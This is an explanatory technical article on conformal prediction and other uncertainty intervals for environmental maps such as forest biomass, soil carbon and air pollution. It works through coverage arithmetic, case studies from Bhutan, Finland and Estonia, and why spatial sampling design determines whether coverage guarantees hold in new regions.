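# Conformal prediction and other uncertainty estimates for environmental maps in regions with little data

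## Predicting the environment where few measurements exist

Maps of forest biomass, soil carbon and air pollution show a value for every place in a region, although people have measured only a small share of those places. A statistical model estimates the rest. Because the model is sometimes badly wrong, a map can also show a range around each value. Conformal prediction is one of several methods for setting the width of that range. These methods use measurements from some places to set the width, but people often want the map most for places that have no measurements. How often the range contains the true value in those places matters to anyone who sells forest carbon or enforces an air quality limit.

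### From scattered measurements to a full map

Map-making starts with reference measurements, which people or instruments take on the ground. In a forest plot, a crew measures the diameter and height of each tree, notes its species, and converts the results into tonnes of biomass per hectare. Soil cores provide reference measurements of carbon, and air monitors provide them for pollution. The map-maker also needs predictors, which are inputs available everywhere on the map, such as elevation, rainfall, or the brightness of the ground in one satellite band. The map-maker fits a model to the places that have both measurements and predictors, then runs it on the predictors for every remaining pixel. The result is usually called a wall-to-wall map.

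Satellites measure proxies for forest biomass, such as height, and models convert these into biomass estimates (GEO, the intergovernmental Group on Earth Observations, 2026). The relationship between proxy and biomass comes from field plots. The map-making guide *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes how global maps used to be mosaics of models tuned to particular regions, while deep learning has moved the field toward single models for the whole world. With a single global model, the estimate for a hectare in a country without plots is based on plots elsewhere.

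Even a small forest with its own plots can be hard to map. Wangchuk and Dorji (2026), in *Optical Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Enable Scalable Carbon Mapping in Himalayan Forests*, used 99 plots across 244.6 hectares of the Kyentshen Community Forest in Bhutan. They narrowed 27 candidate predictors to ten, mostly satellite bands and vegetation indices, and fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, was 68 tonnes per hectare in training and 86 on the test plots. The model also tended to overestimate, with a median prediction of 118 tonnes compared with a median of 105 in the plots.

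An error of 86 tonnes per hectare is large when a typical plot holds 105. If the errors were normally distributed with that spread, a 90% prediction interval would extend about 142 tonnes per hectare either side of the prediction, and its lower end would fall below zero for a typical plot. Wangchuk and Dorji attribute part of the error to saturation, in which the optical signal changes little as biomass increases beyond roughly 300 tonnes per hectare.

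They attribute the rise from 68 to 86 to overfitting, meaning that the model had fitted quirks of its training plots. That may be right, but 86 lies within the ±20 band around their training figure. R², the share of the variation in biomass that a model accounts for, rose from 0.34 in training to 0.42 on the test plots even though the error in tonnes got worse. This can happen when biomass varies more among the test plots, because R² measures the errors relative to that variation. Ninety-nine plots are too few to settle such questions, and since all of them lie in one forest, they provide little evidence of how accurate a map would be elsewhere.

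### Why the measurements cluster

Field data are concentrated where fieldwork is easy and funded. In *Gaps in tropical science from unrepresentative distribution of sampling and citation*, Metcalfe, Anders and colleagues (2025) located 6,370 sampling sites from 2,738 published studies of natural land in the tropics. Moist broadleaf forest covers about 29% of the area but has 68% of the sites, while savannas, deserts and dry forests together cover 57% and have 21%. They estimate that the sampled sites adequately represent the environmental conditions of only about 30% of the tropics, with the worst gaps in dry, open parts of Africa. The count includes every discipline, so it is only indirect evidence of how biomass plots are distributed.

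Metcalfe and colleagues think the likely causes include the location of research stations, the growth of towns and transport routes, and unequal research budgets. They did not test these causes separately, though the five most cited ecoregions all have major field stations or resident populations. Access can also skew what kind of land gets measured. *Identifying knowledge gaps in biodiversity data and their determinants* (2026) notes that people have often altered accessible areas, so the best-sampled land may be ecologically poorer. The factors it examined explained only part of where the gaps fall. For a biomass map, measurements from thinned forest beside a road could be used to represent intact forest further in.

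Soil data come disproportionately from richer, temperate countries. Leipzig University (2020) reported that studies of soil biodiversity and soil function had more sites in temperate forests than in most tropical biomes. The researcher Carlos Guerra attributed this to differences in funding, research focus and infrastructure.

Gaps in air pollution data often follow national borders. OpenAQ, a non-profit that runs a large open database of air measurements, found that 36% of countries have no government monitoring, as reported in Health Policy Watch's *Third of nations collect no air quality data*. Of the people in those countries, nine in ten live in low-income or lower-middle-income ones. Where monitors do exist, they may be of little use to a map-maker because their data are not always shared. The World Economic Forum (2025) cites OpenAQ's finding that 55% of surveyed countries share their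 data publicly and only 27% do so with full transparency. Coverage can also shrink suddenly. In early 2025 the US State Department closed its overseas monitoring programme, and 36 countries with 3.4 billion people lost public access to reference-grade monitoring, according to the *Clean Air Investment Update 2025* (2025) from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute.

### Filling gaps from orbit

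One response is to measure something closer to the quantity itself from space. GEDI, a NASA laser instrument on the International Space Station, times the light returning from leaves, branches and the ground to measure the height and layering of a forest. The user guide to its current biomass product, *GEDI L4A Footprint Level Aboveground Biomass Density, Version 3* (Oak Ridge National Laboratory DAAC, 2026), describes circular footprints about 25 metres across, spaced 60 metres apart along each track, with 600 metres between tracks. A single pass therefore samples little more than 1% of the ground beneath it.

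GEDI still needs field plots to estimate biomass from laser heights. Its science team fitted the models that link the two using 11,687 simulated laser returns from 24 countries. They simulated the returns from airborne laser surveys because GEDI's footprints will rarely land on a field plot. ORNL DAAC lists the regions with too little of this data: the forests of continental Asia, the evergreen forests of the Southeast Asian islands, and savannas and deciduous tropical forests worldwide. The product still includes a 90% interval for every footprint. Its width is a standard error times a multiplier from the t-distribution, calculated in the model's square-root or logarithmic units and then converted back to tonnes. The standard error comes from the fit to the available plots, so in a region without plots it reflects how well the model fitted data from other regions.

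Duncanson, Leitold and colleagues (2026) note in *West African Footprint-Level GEDI Aboveground Biomass Estimates* that GEDI's global models used no West African reference data. They gathered new field plots and drone laser surveys in Ghana, fitted new models that predict biomass from canopy height alone, and applied them to GEDI footprints in 15 countries. They expect the new estimates to be more accurate in the region. That is plausible, but they could assess the models only in Ghana, and the estimates for the other 14 countries rely on the relation between height and biomass found there.

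GEDI provides no biomass estimates between its laser tracks, so a second model has to predict them from satellite imagery. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, did this for five forest regions, from Maine to the Colombian lowlands. They treated GEDI's estimates as the values to predict and state that their intervals leave out GEDI's own error. Each interval therefore gives a range for what GEDI would have reported at a location, and the true biomass may be further from the prediction than the interval suggests.

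### Intervals and coverage

Suppose a biomass model's errors have a standard deviation of 20 tonnes per hectare in the region where the map-maker calibrated it and 28 in the region where people use it. For simplicity, assume the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero in both regions.

A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the true value at one place with a stated probability. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the prediction. With a standard deviation of 20 tonnes, that is about 33 tonnes, so a hectare with a prediction of 150 tonnes has an interval of 117 to 183. On maps, a *confidence interval* is a range for an average or total over an area. If errors were independent between hectares, the 90% confidence interval for the average over 100 hectares would be only ±3.3 tonnes, a tenth of the width for a single hectare.

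Errors on real maps are rarely independent. A model that predicts too much biomass at one pixel will probably do so at the next, because both pixels have the same kind of forest and are affected by the same gaps in the training data. This similarity between neighbouring errors is called *spatial autocorrelation*, and it makes the true range for an average wider than ±3.3.

The stated 90% is the *nominal coverage*. The share of true values that actually fall inside their intervals is the achieved coverage, or simply *coverage*. In the new region, the errors have a standard deviation of 28 tonnes, but the map-maker doesn't know this and still uses ±33. The coverage there is 2Φ(32.9/28) − 1, or about 76%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. About one true value in four falls outside its interval, instead of the one in ten that the map's users expect. The intervals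 would have to be ±46 tonnes to restore 90% coverage.

An average over the whole map can hide this shortfall. If nine-tenths of the mapped hectares lie in the calibrated region and one-tenth in the new one, *marginal coverage*, the average over all places, is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 76%, or 88.6%. That is close to nominal, even though *regional coverage* in the new region is only 76%. Sialelli and colleagues warn that a model can do well on a global test set and still be systematically overconfident in particular biomes. Young and Keshav found that most biomass-mapping papers report an overall error or the spread of an ensemble, and that few studies of maps made from GEDI test whether intervals reach their nominal coverage.

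Coverage alone is easy to achieve. An interval from zero to 1,000 tonnes per hectare would contain the true value for almost every forest on Earth but would be too wide to be useful, so any comparison of methods should also include *interval width*. If two methods have the same coverage in a region, the one with narrower intervals is more useful there.

### How a new region can differ

The numbers in the example are not enough to determine why the errors grew from 20 to 28. One possibility is *covariate shift*, where the predictors have a different distribution in the new region but the same relation to the outcome. Tall forest might be rare in the calibration region and common in the new one, while a given height corresponds to the same biomass in both. If the model makes larger errors in tall forest, its overall error will be larger in the new region.

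The other possibility is *relation shift*, in which the same predictors go with different outcomes. Two forests 30 metres tall can hold very different amounts of biomass if one has denser wood or more closely packed trunks. Relation shift may have occurred in Laos, where Zhou, Taylor and Tang (2025) compared the then-current GEDI biomass product with the country's forest inventory and found average errors from −54 to +106 tonnes per hectare, depending on forest type. Relation shift would produce such a pattern, but they also point to the choice of model as a source of error.

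Covariate shift is easier to detect than a change in the relationship between the predictors and the mapped variable, because predictors are available everywhere. For instance, GEDI's biomass product flags footprints whose laser heights lie outside the range of the training data. Such flags can't detect when the same heights correspond to a different biomass in a new region, which requires measuring biomass there.

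### Noise and ignorance

An interval has to allow for two sources of error. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the scatter that remains however many plots the map-maker adds. Two hectares with identical predictor values can still differ in biomass, and the reference measurements have their own errors because crews estimate a tree's weight from its dimensions. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from too little data or a poor choice of model. New plots can reduce it, which was the purpose of the fieldwork in Ghana. What counts as noise depends on the predictors. If a satellite could tell tree species apart, a model could learn to explain some of the variation that is now treated as noise.

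Suppose the 20-tonne error in the calibration region is all noise. If the rise to 28 in the new region comes from a lack of local data, plots there could bring the error back toward 20. If the forest there is more varied, extra plots would leave the error at 28, but the map-maker would learn that 28 is the right figure and could widen the intervals to match. Sialelli and colleagues caution that many methods measure only the model's uncertainty, which is one part of the total error.

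### The methods, and what depends on them

Conformal prediction calculates a model's errors at measurements kept out of training, then sets the interval width so that the intervals would have contained the stated share of those measurements. A Bayesian neural network uses probability distributions instead of fixed weights and combines the resulting spread of predictions with an estimate of the noise to produce an interval. An ensemble consists of several models for the same task, and the differences between their predictions serve as a measure of uncertainty.

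In carbon accounting, the width of the uncertainty interval affects how many carbon credits a forest project can sell. Young and Keshav note that the crediting programmes Verified Carbon Standard and ART TREES require developers to validate biomass estimates from maps and to carry the uncertainty of those estimates through to the reported confidence intervals. Some rules cut the credits when the uncertainty is large, which gives sellers a reason to prefer narrow intervals, even when these overstate the precision of the credits. According to Sialelli and colleagues, intervals that are too wide waste money on verification.

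An air quality regulator faces a similar choice. Suppose the legal limit for fine particles is 25 micrograms per cubic metre and the map shows 21 in a town without a monitor. The regulator would probably take no action if the interval were 18 to 24, but if it were 13 to 29, the sensible step would be to send a monitor.

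## How conformal prediction turns past errors into intervals

Conformal prediction needs only a model's errors at measurements kept out of training, so it works with any model that predicts a value for every place on a map, even an inaccurate one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the earliest form of the idea to 1998 work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik. The most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*, dates from 2002.

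### From ten errors to an interval

The map-maker splits the reference measurements at random into a training set and a calibration set, and fits the model to the training set alone. Each calibration point then gets a *score*, which in the simplest case is the absolute error

s = |y − f(x)|,

where y is the measured value, x stands for the predictors and f(x) is the model's prediction. Suppose the calibration set has ten forest plots, and their scores in tonnes per hectare, from smallest to largest, are 4, 7, 11, 15, 18, 22, 27, 33, 41 and 58.

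For a nominal coverage of 1 − α, the map-maker takes the k-th smallest of the m scores, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. A 90% interval has α = 0.1, so k is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, rounded up to 10. The tenth score is 58. This is the threshold q, and the map-maker adds it to and subtracts it from every prediction on the map, so a hectare with a prediction of 150 tonnes gets an interval of 92 to 208. For 80% intervals, k is 9, the threshold is 41, and the same hectare gets 109 to 191.

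We multiply by 11, although there are only ten scores, because the score of a new plot is equally likely to fall into any of 11 slots: below the smallest score, between two neighbouring scores, or above the largest. Nine of those slots lie below 41, so intervals of ±41 have a coverage of 9/11, or 82%, even though they would have contained 90% of the calibration measurements.

The formula also sets a minimum number of calibration points for a finite interval. With eight points and 90% coverage, k is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, but there is no ninth score. By convention the threshold is then infinite, and the interval contains every possible value. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine points, and with exactly nine, its width depends entirely on the largest error. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 points.

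Calibration plots have to stay out of training because models usually fit their own training data better than new data. Errors at the training plots would be too small and would make the intervals too narrow. The map-maker can't use the calibration plots to choose between two models either, as an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows. The model with the smaller calibration errors may have done better on those plots by chance, and the guarantee no longer holds for it.

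### Why the guarantee holds

The calibration scores are s₁ to sₘ, and sₘ₊₁ is the score at a new place. That score is unknown until someone measures the new place, but the interval there contains the true value exactly when sₘ₊₁ ≤ q. The proof shows how often this happens.

It relies on *exchangeability*, the condition that the joint distribution of all m + 1 scores stays the same when someone shuffles their order. The new score is then as likely to be the smallest of the m + 1 as it is to be the largest or anything in between. If no two scores are equal, each rank has probability 1/(m + 1). The new score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the k smallest of all m + 1 scores, so

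P(sₘ₊₁ ≤ q) = k/(m + 1).

Since k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up, it is at least that number and exceeds it by less than one. Dividing by m + 1 gives both bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the true value) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m + 1).

With ten plots, the probability is 10/11, or 90.9%. With 1,000 plots, it can't exceed 90.1%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out this argument and note that only the upper bound requires that no scores are tied. When many scores are equal, coverage can be well above the nominal level.

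Scores are exchangeable if the calibration plots and the new place are drawn at random from the same set of pixels. This holds even if neighbouring pixels have similar errors, because the random draw makes every order of the scores equally likely. Using plots beside roads to calibrate a map of the forest further in doesn't meet this sampling condition, nor does using plots in one country for a map of another.

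### What "distribution-free" means

Statisticians call the guarantee *distribution-free* because it holds whatever the shape of the errors, whereas intervals of ±1.645 standard deviations depend on the errors following a bell curve. Conformal prediction takes its threshold from the errors themselves, so the guarantee holds even when the errors are lopsided or a few are huge. It also holds when the model is poor, although the intervals are then wide. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the coverage would be correct even if the scores were random noise, though the intervals would be useless.

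However, the 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the map-maker could have drawn. If the plots in the map-maker's set happen to be easy to predict, the threshold will be too low for the whole map.

The size of this effect follows from the ranks. Imagine replacing each score with the share of all possible scores that lie below it. If the plots are independent draws, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage that results from one calibration set is the k-th smallest of them. The k-th smallest of m such numbers follows a Beta(k, m + 1 − k) distribution, which gives these figures for 90% intervals:

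| Calibration points | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | Beta(46, 5) | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 200 | Beta(181, 20) | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

If the Bhutan project set aside half of its 99 plots, it would have about 50 calibration points. About one in nine calibration sets of that size would produce intervals with less than 85% coverage, and the map-maker couldn't tell from those 50 plots that the coverage was too low. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% but is about ten times as many plots as the Bhutan project had in total.

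A better model makes the intervals narrower, but their coverage still varies just as much from one calibration set to another. In *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, Marques (2023) derived the exact distribution of coverage for future measurements that are exchangeable with the calibration data. This distribution depends only on the nominal level, the number of calibration points and, for a finite batch of future measurements, the size of the batch.

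A cautious map-maker can use a larger score than the formula requires. With 50 plots, the formula gives the fifth-largest score, and there is a 57% chance that the intervals' actual coverage is at least 90%. Using the second-largest score raises that chance to 97% but widens the intervals. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the general rule for this adjustment, which requires draws to be independent, not just exchangeable.

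The guarantee also applies only to marginal coverage, so coverage within a region can still fall short. Statisticians have proved that no distribution-free method can guarantee 90% coverage for every combination of predictor values without making the intervals uselessly wide. Map-makers can instead adapt the interval width to the location, or guarantee coverage for each of a limited number of groups.

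### Intervals that adapt to the place

When the score is the absolute error, every interval on the map has the same width. A range of ±58 tonnes per hectare is too wide for a young plantation with 20 tonnes per hectare, and it may be too narrow for old forest with 300.

One solution is to divide each error by u(x), an estimate of how large the error is likely to be at that place:

s = |y − f(x)| / u(x), with the interval f(x) ± q·u(x).

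The uncertainty estimate u(x) could be the spread of predictions in an ensemble, or the output of a second model trained to predict the size of the first model's errors. Calibration corrects errors in the estimate's overall scale, so if u(x) is half as large as it should be everywhere, the multiplier q doubles. But a single q can't correct an estimate that is too small in dry forest and too large in wet forest.

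*Conformalized quantile regression*, introduced in 2019, starts from a model that predicts a lower limit L(x) and an upper limit U(x) directly. For a 90% interval these are estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome, given the predictors. To fit the 95th percentile, the map-maker penalises each tonne of underprediction 19 times as heavily as a tonne of overprediction, which pushes the estimate up until only about 5% of the training measurements exceed it. These limits rarely have exactly the right coverage on new data, so the calibration set provides a correction. The score is the distance from the measurement to the nearer limit, with a minus sign if the measurement lies inside:

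s = max{L(x) − y, y − U(x)}, with the interval [L(x) − q, U(x) + q].

Suppose the model's limits for a plot are 90 and 190 tonnes. A measurement of 200 gives a score of 10, and a measurement of 150 gives −40. If the threshold q is 6, every interval on the map grows by 6 tonnes at each end, and this one becomes 84 to 196. If q is negative, the original intervals were too wide, and the correction shrinks them. The interval doesn't have to be symmetric around the prediction, which is useful for quantities such as soil carbon that can't fall below zero but are occasionally very high. Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer this method to scaled errors, because a standard deviation may have no fixed relation to the percentiles that define an interval.

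### Separate thresholds for groups

The correction q is still the same everywhere, so one kind of land can have too little coverage while another has too much. If the map-maker knows which group each pixel belongs to, such as its land use, each group g can have its own threshold:

q_g = the ⌈(1 − α)(m_g + 1)⌉-th smallest score among the m_g calibration points in group g.

The rank argument then applies within each group, and the coverage guarantee holds for each group separately, as long as the calibration points and new places in that group are exchangeable. However, each group has fewer calibration points than the full set. A thousand points divided equally among 20 land types leaves 50 for each, so coverage within a type varies as shown in the table's row for 50. A type with fewer than nine points gets an infinite 90% interval.

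The map-maker may not know which groups matter. *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2026) finds them from the predictors with a self-organizing map, a kind of neural network. The network is fitted only to the training predictors. It arranges typical predictor values, called prototypes, on a grid of cells so that similar prototypes are close together. Each calibration point belongs to the cell with the nearest prototype, and a new place gets its threshold from the calibration scores in its own cell.

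Coverage is at least 1 − α in every cell if each threshold uses only that cell's scores, but many cells will have too few. Berthier and colleagues therefore also allow a threshold to use the scores of neighbouring cells on the grid. This has a cost when errors differ between neighbours. The coverage in cell k is then at least

1 − α − ε_k,

where ε_k measures how different the scores are. For each cell in the neighbourhood, it takes the largest gap between that cell's cumulative distribution of scores and cell k's, then averages these gaps, with more weight for cells that contain more of the population. If ε_k is 0.03, a nominal 90% interval has at least 87% coverage in that cell. If even the neighbourhood has too few points, a third option adds the cells with the most similar prototypes.

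They tested the method on five regression and five classification datasets. To avoid judging it by its own groups, they used a different algorithm to divide each dataset into 25 clusters, then measured how far coverage in the clusters was from the nominal level. On all ten datasets, the average gap was smaller than with a single threshold. The reduction averaged 14.8%, and the intervals or sets of classes were 3.0% larger. The gain is consistent but modest, since a gap of five percentage points would shrink to about 4.3. The calibration and test data also came from the same distribution, so the test doesn't cover new regions.

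### Finnish forests

Researchers have only recently applied conformal prediction to environmental maps. In *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction* (2024), Singh, Robinson and colleagues reviewed 87 published map datasets made with machine learning and found that only 18 had any estimate of uncertainty. They applied conformalized quantile regression to a map of canopy height in Africa, using GEDI heights as the truth. The 95% intervals contained the GEDI height 95.15% of the time and were 9.28 metres wide on average. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Soil Organic Carbon Estimation from Remote Sensing Data* (2024), Kakhani, Alamdar and colleagues combined conformal prediction with a random forest to estimate soil carbon in Europe.

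In *Uncertainty quantification for forest attribute maps with conformal prediction*, Kuronen, Räty and colleagues (2025) mapped total wood volume, the volume of broadleaved trees, and forest height in Finland. They had much better field data than most map-makers have, with 30,433 plots from the national forest inventory, which places plots systematically across the country. They separately studied 2,734 plots in central Finland, where airborne laser data were also available.

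Kuronen and colleagues used k-nearest neighbours, which Finland also uses for its national forest maps. For each pixel, the model finds the k field plots with the most similar predictor values and averages their measurements. The researchers found that 90% intervals calculated from the standard deviation of those measurements, assuming a bell curve, can contain the true value far less than 90% of the time. This is partly because a handful of plots gives an unreliable estimate of the spread. Even if five neighbours and the new plot all came from the same bell curve, an interval extending 1.645 times the neighbours' standard deviation on either side of their average would contain the new value only about 75% of the time. Conformal calibration brought coverage very close to 90%.

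They didn't need a separate calibration set for this. With nearest neighbours it is easy to leave out one plot at a time, predict it from all the others, and use the resulting errors as scores. This *jackknife* method keeps every plot available for prediction, but its guarantee is weaker. Kuronen and colleagues proved that coverage is at least

1 − α − 2√(k/n),

where n is the number of plots. In central Finland they used 70% of the plots for fitting and calibration, about 1,900. With five neighbours the bound for a nominal 90% interval is then only about 80%, while for the whole country it is about 87%. Actual coverage on the remaining 30% of plots, averaged over ten random splits, was much closer to 90% than the bound requires.

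The intervals for forest height were reasonably narrow, with the median 90% interval extending 2.4 metres either side of the prediction in a sample area of nine square kilometres. They tended to be wider at the edges of forest stands and around gaps in the canopy. Broadleaved volume was harder to handle because many Finnish plots have no broadleaved trees. Some quantile methods predicted a lower limit of exactly zero for most of these plots, which produced many tied scores. Coverage rose above 90%, and the correction could do little to lower it.

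These results are good evidence that the method works when plots represent the forest being mapped. The test plots came from the same inventory as the calibration plots, and Kuronen and colleagues stress that calibration data should be a representative sample of the target area. They warn that plots collected for another purpose may be unsuitable. Even in Finland, the plots don't match the mapped forest perfectly, because loggers can cut a stand between the field visit and the satellite image. The researchers removed plots where they detected a clear-cut.

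### Estonian soils

*Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for Random Forest-based digital soil mapping* (Hints, Aunap and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of making 90% intervals for soil organic carbon in Estonia, using 1,004 samples and 16 predictors. Hints, Aunap and colleagues divided the samples into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four.

Their baseline was a quantile regression forest, a random forest that estimates percentiles as well as an average. Two methods corrected the forest's limits with conformalized quantile regression, one using a single threshold and the other a separate threshold for each land use. A third method fitted a second forest to the absolute errors and used it to set a local interval width. The simplest method used absolute errors to give each land use one fixed width. The table shows the share of samples that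 fell inside their intervals and the average interval width in percentage points of soil carbon.

| Method | All samples | Arable | Forest | Grassland | Wetland | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile forest, uncorrected | 92% | 93% | 90% | 94% | 97% | 19.7 |
| Conformalized, one threshold | 90% | 89% | 88% | 92% | 100% | 20.4 |
| Conformalized, threshold per land use | 92% | 94% | 90% | 93% | 89% | 20.6 |
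| Second forest fitted to the errors | 94% | 95% | 94% | 92% | 94% | 21.3 |
| Absolute errors, one width per land use | 91% | 93% | 90% | 92% | 91% | 27.8 |

All five methods had overall coverage close to 90%, including the quantile forest without conformal correction. Adding the correction changed coverage only from 92% to 90% and made the average interval slightly wider. A single threshold changes the width of every interval by the same amount, but the median width fell from 11.2 to 7.0 points on arable land and rose from 19.2 to 44.0 in wetlands. The underlying percentile estimates therefore probably differed too, perhaps because the conformal version had to reserve some samples for calibration.

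Separate thresholds had the clearest effect in wetlands, where coverage fell from 100% to 89% and the average width from 40 points to 30. But there were only 35 wetland samples, so the five methods' coverage there, which ranged from 89% to 100%, corresponds to between 31 and 35 samples inside their intervals. If a method's true coverage were 90%, its intervals would contain all 35 samples about one time in 40. The single threshold may therefore have been too generous in wetlands, but its result differs from the land-use version's by only four samples. Hints and colleagues also advise caution about this result.

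Although coverage was near 90%, the intervals were too wide to be informative. On arable land the average interval was around four times as wide as the median prediction, and in wetlands it was about one and a half times as wide. A farmer would learn almost nothing from such a range about whether a field had gained a percentage point of carbon.

Intervals can have good coverage and still be poor, as the method with one width per land use shows. On arable land it gave every field a range of about 16 percentage points either side of the prediction, although predictions there were typically only a few percent. Much of each interval therefore lay below zero, which is impossible. The quantile methods mostly avoided this because their intervals on arable land, forest and grassland extended roughly three times as far above the prediction as below it. Hints and colleagues also calculated an *interval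 score*, which is the width of each 90% interval plus 20 times the distance by which the measurement falls outside it, so lower scores are better. The fixed widths had the worst score, while the three quantile methods were nearly equal.

Good coverage within each land use also didn't guarantee good coverage when the samples were grouped in other ways. When the researchers grouped them by predicted carbon, the two methods with symmetric intervals had too much coverage where predictions were low and too little where they were intermediate to high. Setting a separate threshold for each land use can't prevent this, because each land use includes soils with both low and high carbon.

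Hints and colleagues also checked whether intervals were wider where the predictors were unlike those in the training data. For most methods, interval width had almost no correlation with this dissimilarity. For the forest fitted to the errors, the correlation was −0.24, so intervals tended to be somewhat narrower in unfamiliar conditions. Estonia offers only a limited test, since just 1.7% of its pixels fell outside the model's area of applicability, the part of the map where predictor values resemble the training data. Still, some unfamiliar places had intervals no wider than usual, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the training data included similar land.

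## Why the guarantee fails when the region of use differs

The rank argument behind conformal prediction requires the new place's score to be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. In a different region, the map-maker can still calculate a threshold, but that condition may not hold. If the model makes larger errors there, too many new scores exceed the threshold.

Exchangeability depends on how the locations were chosen, so spatial autocorrelation does not necessarily violate it. Accounts of this problem often blame autocorrelation, and two of them overstate its effect. Sialelli and colleagues write that it violates exchangeability, and Poisot writes in *Conformal Prediction quantifies the uncertainty of Species Distribution Models* that data with a spatial structure will almost never be exchangeable.

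### Random locations keep the guarantee

Suppose a model's absolute error rises steadily along a 100-kilometre strip of forest, from zero at the western end to 50 tonnes per hectare at the eastern end. Neighbouring hectares have almost identical errors, so the autocorrelation is about as strong as it can be. A crew picks ten calibration plots at random along the strip. The threshold for 90% intervals is the largest of the ten errors, which is the error at the easternmost plot. A new hectare, also picked at random, falls outside its interval only if it lies east of all ten plots. The new hectare and the ten plots are equally likely to be the easternmost, so this happens one time in 11. Coverage is therefore 10/11, or 91%, which matches the result of the rank argument.

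Now suppose the crew picks its ten plots from the western half only. The threshold can't exceed 25 tonnes, but every hectare in the eastern half has a larger error, so coverage there is zero. Only the choice of plots has changed, not the forest, the model or the autocorrelation.

Mao, Martin and Reich (2022) proved the general result in *Valid Model-Free Spatial Prediction*. Sᵢ is the i-th location and Y(Sᵢ) is the true value there. If the locations are drawn independently from the same distribution over an area, the pairs (Sᵢ, Y(Sᵢ)) are exchangeable, whatever the surface Y looks like. The 2020 preprint by Mao and colleagues contains a short proof. If the surface is fixed, as the real forest is on the day of the survey, each pair depends only on its own random location, so the pairs are independent and have the same distribution. Averaging over all the surfaces that might have existed makes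 nearby values dependent, but it treats every position in the sequence the same way, so the pairs stay exchangeable.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect with dependence over time. One experiment used 3,444 half-hourly records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, predicting each later record from the earlier ones. Nominal 90% intervals contained 85.2% of the true values, and coverage was lowest in the middle of the period, when transfers were noisier. When the test was repeated with the same records in random order, coverage was 89.9%.

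For a map, the equivalent of shuffling is a random sample of locations. *Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) treats the guarantee as a property of the survey design. In this view, the values on the map are fixed and only the surveyors' choice of places is random. In a cluster sample, crews measure several plots close together to save travel. Unlike a simple random sample, these plots are not exchangeable with a new place drawn at random from the map. If the surveyors picked both the clusters and the plots within them at random, the map-maker can keep one random plot from each cluster. These plots are exchangeable with a plot from a new cluster, but this method discards most of the data.

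The guarantee is harder to restore with roadside plots. Wieczorek's results for unequal sampling require every place on the map to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Nobody knows that chance for plots that a crew chose for convenience, and it is zero for forest that no crew would have reached.

Sialelli and colleagues point out that autocorrelation makes nearby points partly redundant, so a calibration set can contain less information than the same number of independent measurements. This matters when plots are clustered or stations stand at fixed sites. But when plot locations are chosen independently at random on one existing map, the scores are independent draws from that map's errors. Coverage from 50 such plots then varies by about four percentage points, as it would without autocorrelation.

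Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, point out that even under random sampling, split conformal prediction produces intervals that are valid but wider than they need to be. The method ignores measured errors near a new place, which help to predict the error there.

Weather and pollution stations rarely stand at random locations, so the guarantee should be treated with caution. *Gaussian Process Decorrelation for Spatiotemporal Deep Learning-Based Snow Water Equivalent Prediction* (2026), which covers the water stored in snow, treats exchangeability as an assumption that may hold only approximately. The researchers could not establish the guarantee because of the dependence among stations, years and days.

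### How errors in the new region reduce coverage

In the running example, the biomass model's errors have a standard deviation of 20 tonnes per hectare in the calibration region, so a large calibration set gives 90% intervals of about ±33 tonnes. The table shows how often those intervals contain the true value in several kinds of new region, assuming normally distributed errors. The offset is the average amount by which the true biomass exceeds the prediction.

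| Errors in the new region | Coverage | True value above the interval | True value below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 20, no offset | 90.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Standard deviation 28, no offset | 76.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Standard deviation 20, offset 15 | 80.6% | 18.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard deviation 28, offset 15 | 69.5% | 26.1% | 4.4% |
| Standard deviation 14, no offset | 98.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

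The second row is the familiar case of larger errors. The third row has the same scatter as the calibration region, but the model predicts 15 tonnes too little on average, perhaps because the trees have denser wood. Coverage is

Φ((32.9 − 15)/20) − Φ((−32.9 − 15)/20) = 0.815 − 0.008,

or about 81%. This is a smaller loss than in the second row, but nearly all the misses are on the same side. If the model predicted 15 tonnes too much instead, the true biomass would fall below the interval 18.5% of the time, and a project selling carbon would be overstating what it has. An offset also remains when someone averages the map over many hectares, whereas independent errors would largely cancel.

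An offset and larger scatter also need different remedies. If local plots reveal the offset, the map-maker can add 15 tonnes to every prediction and keep the ±33-tonne intervals. Without that correction, the intervals would have to widen to about ±41 tonnes to restore 90% coverage. If the scatter is larger, the map-maker needs wider intervals or a better model.
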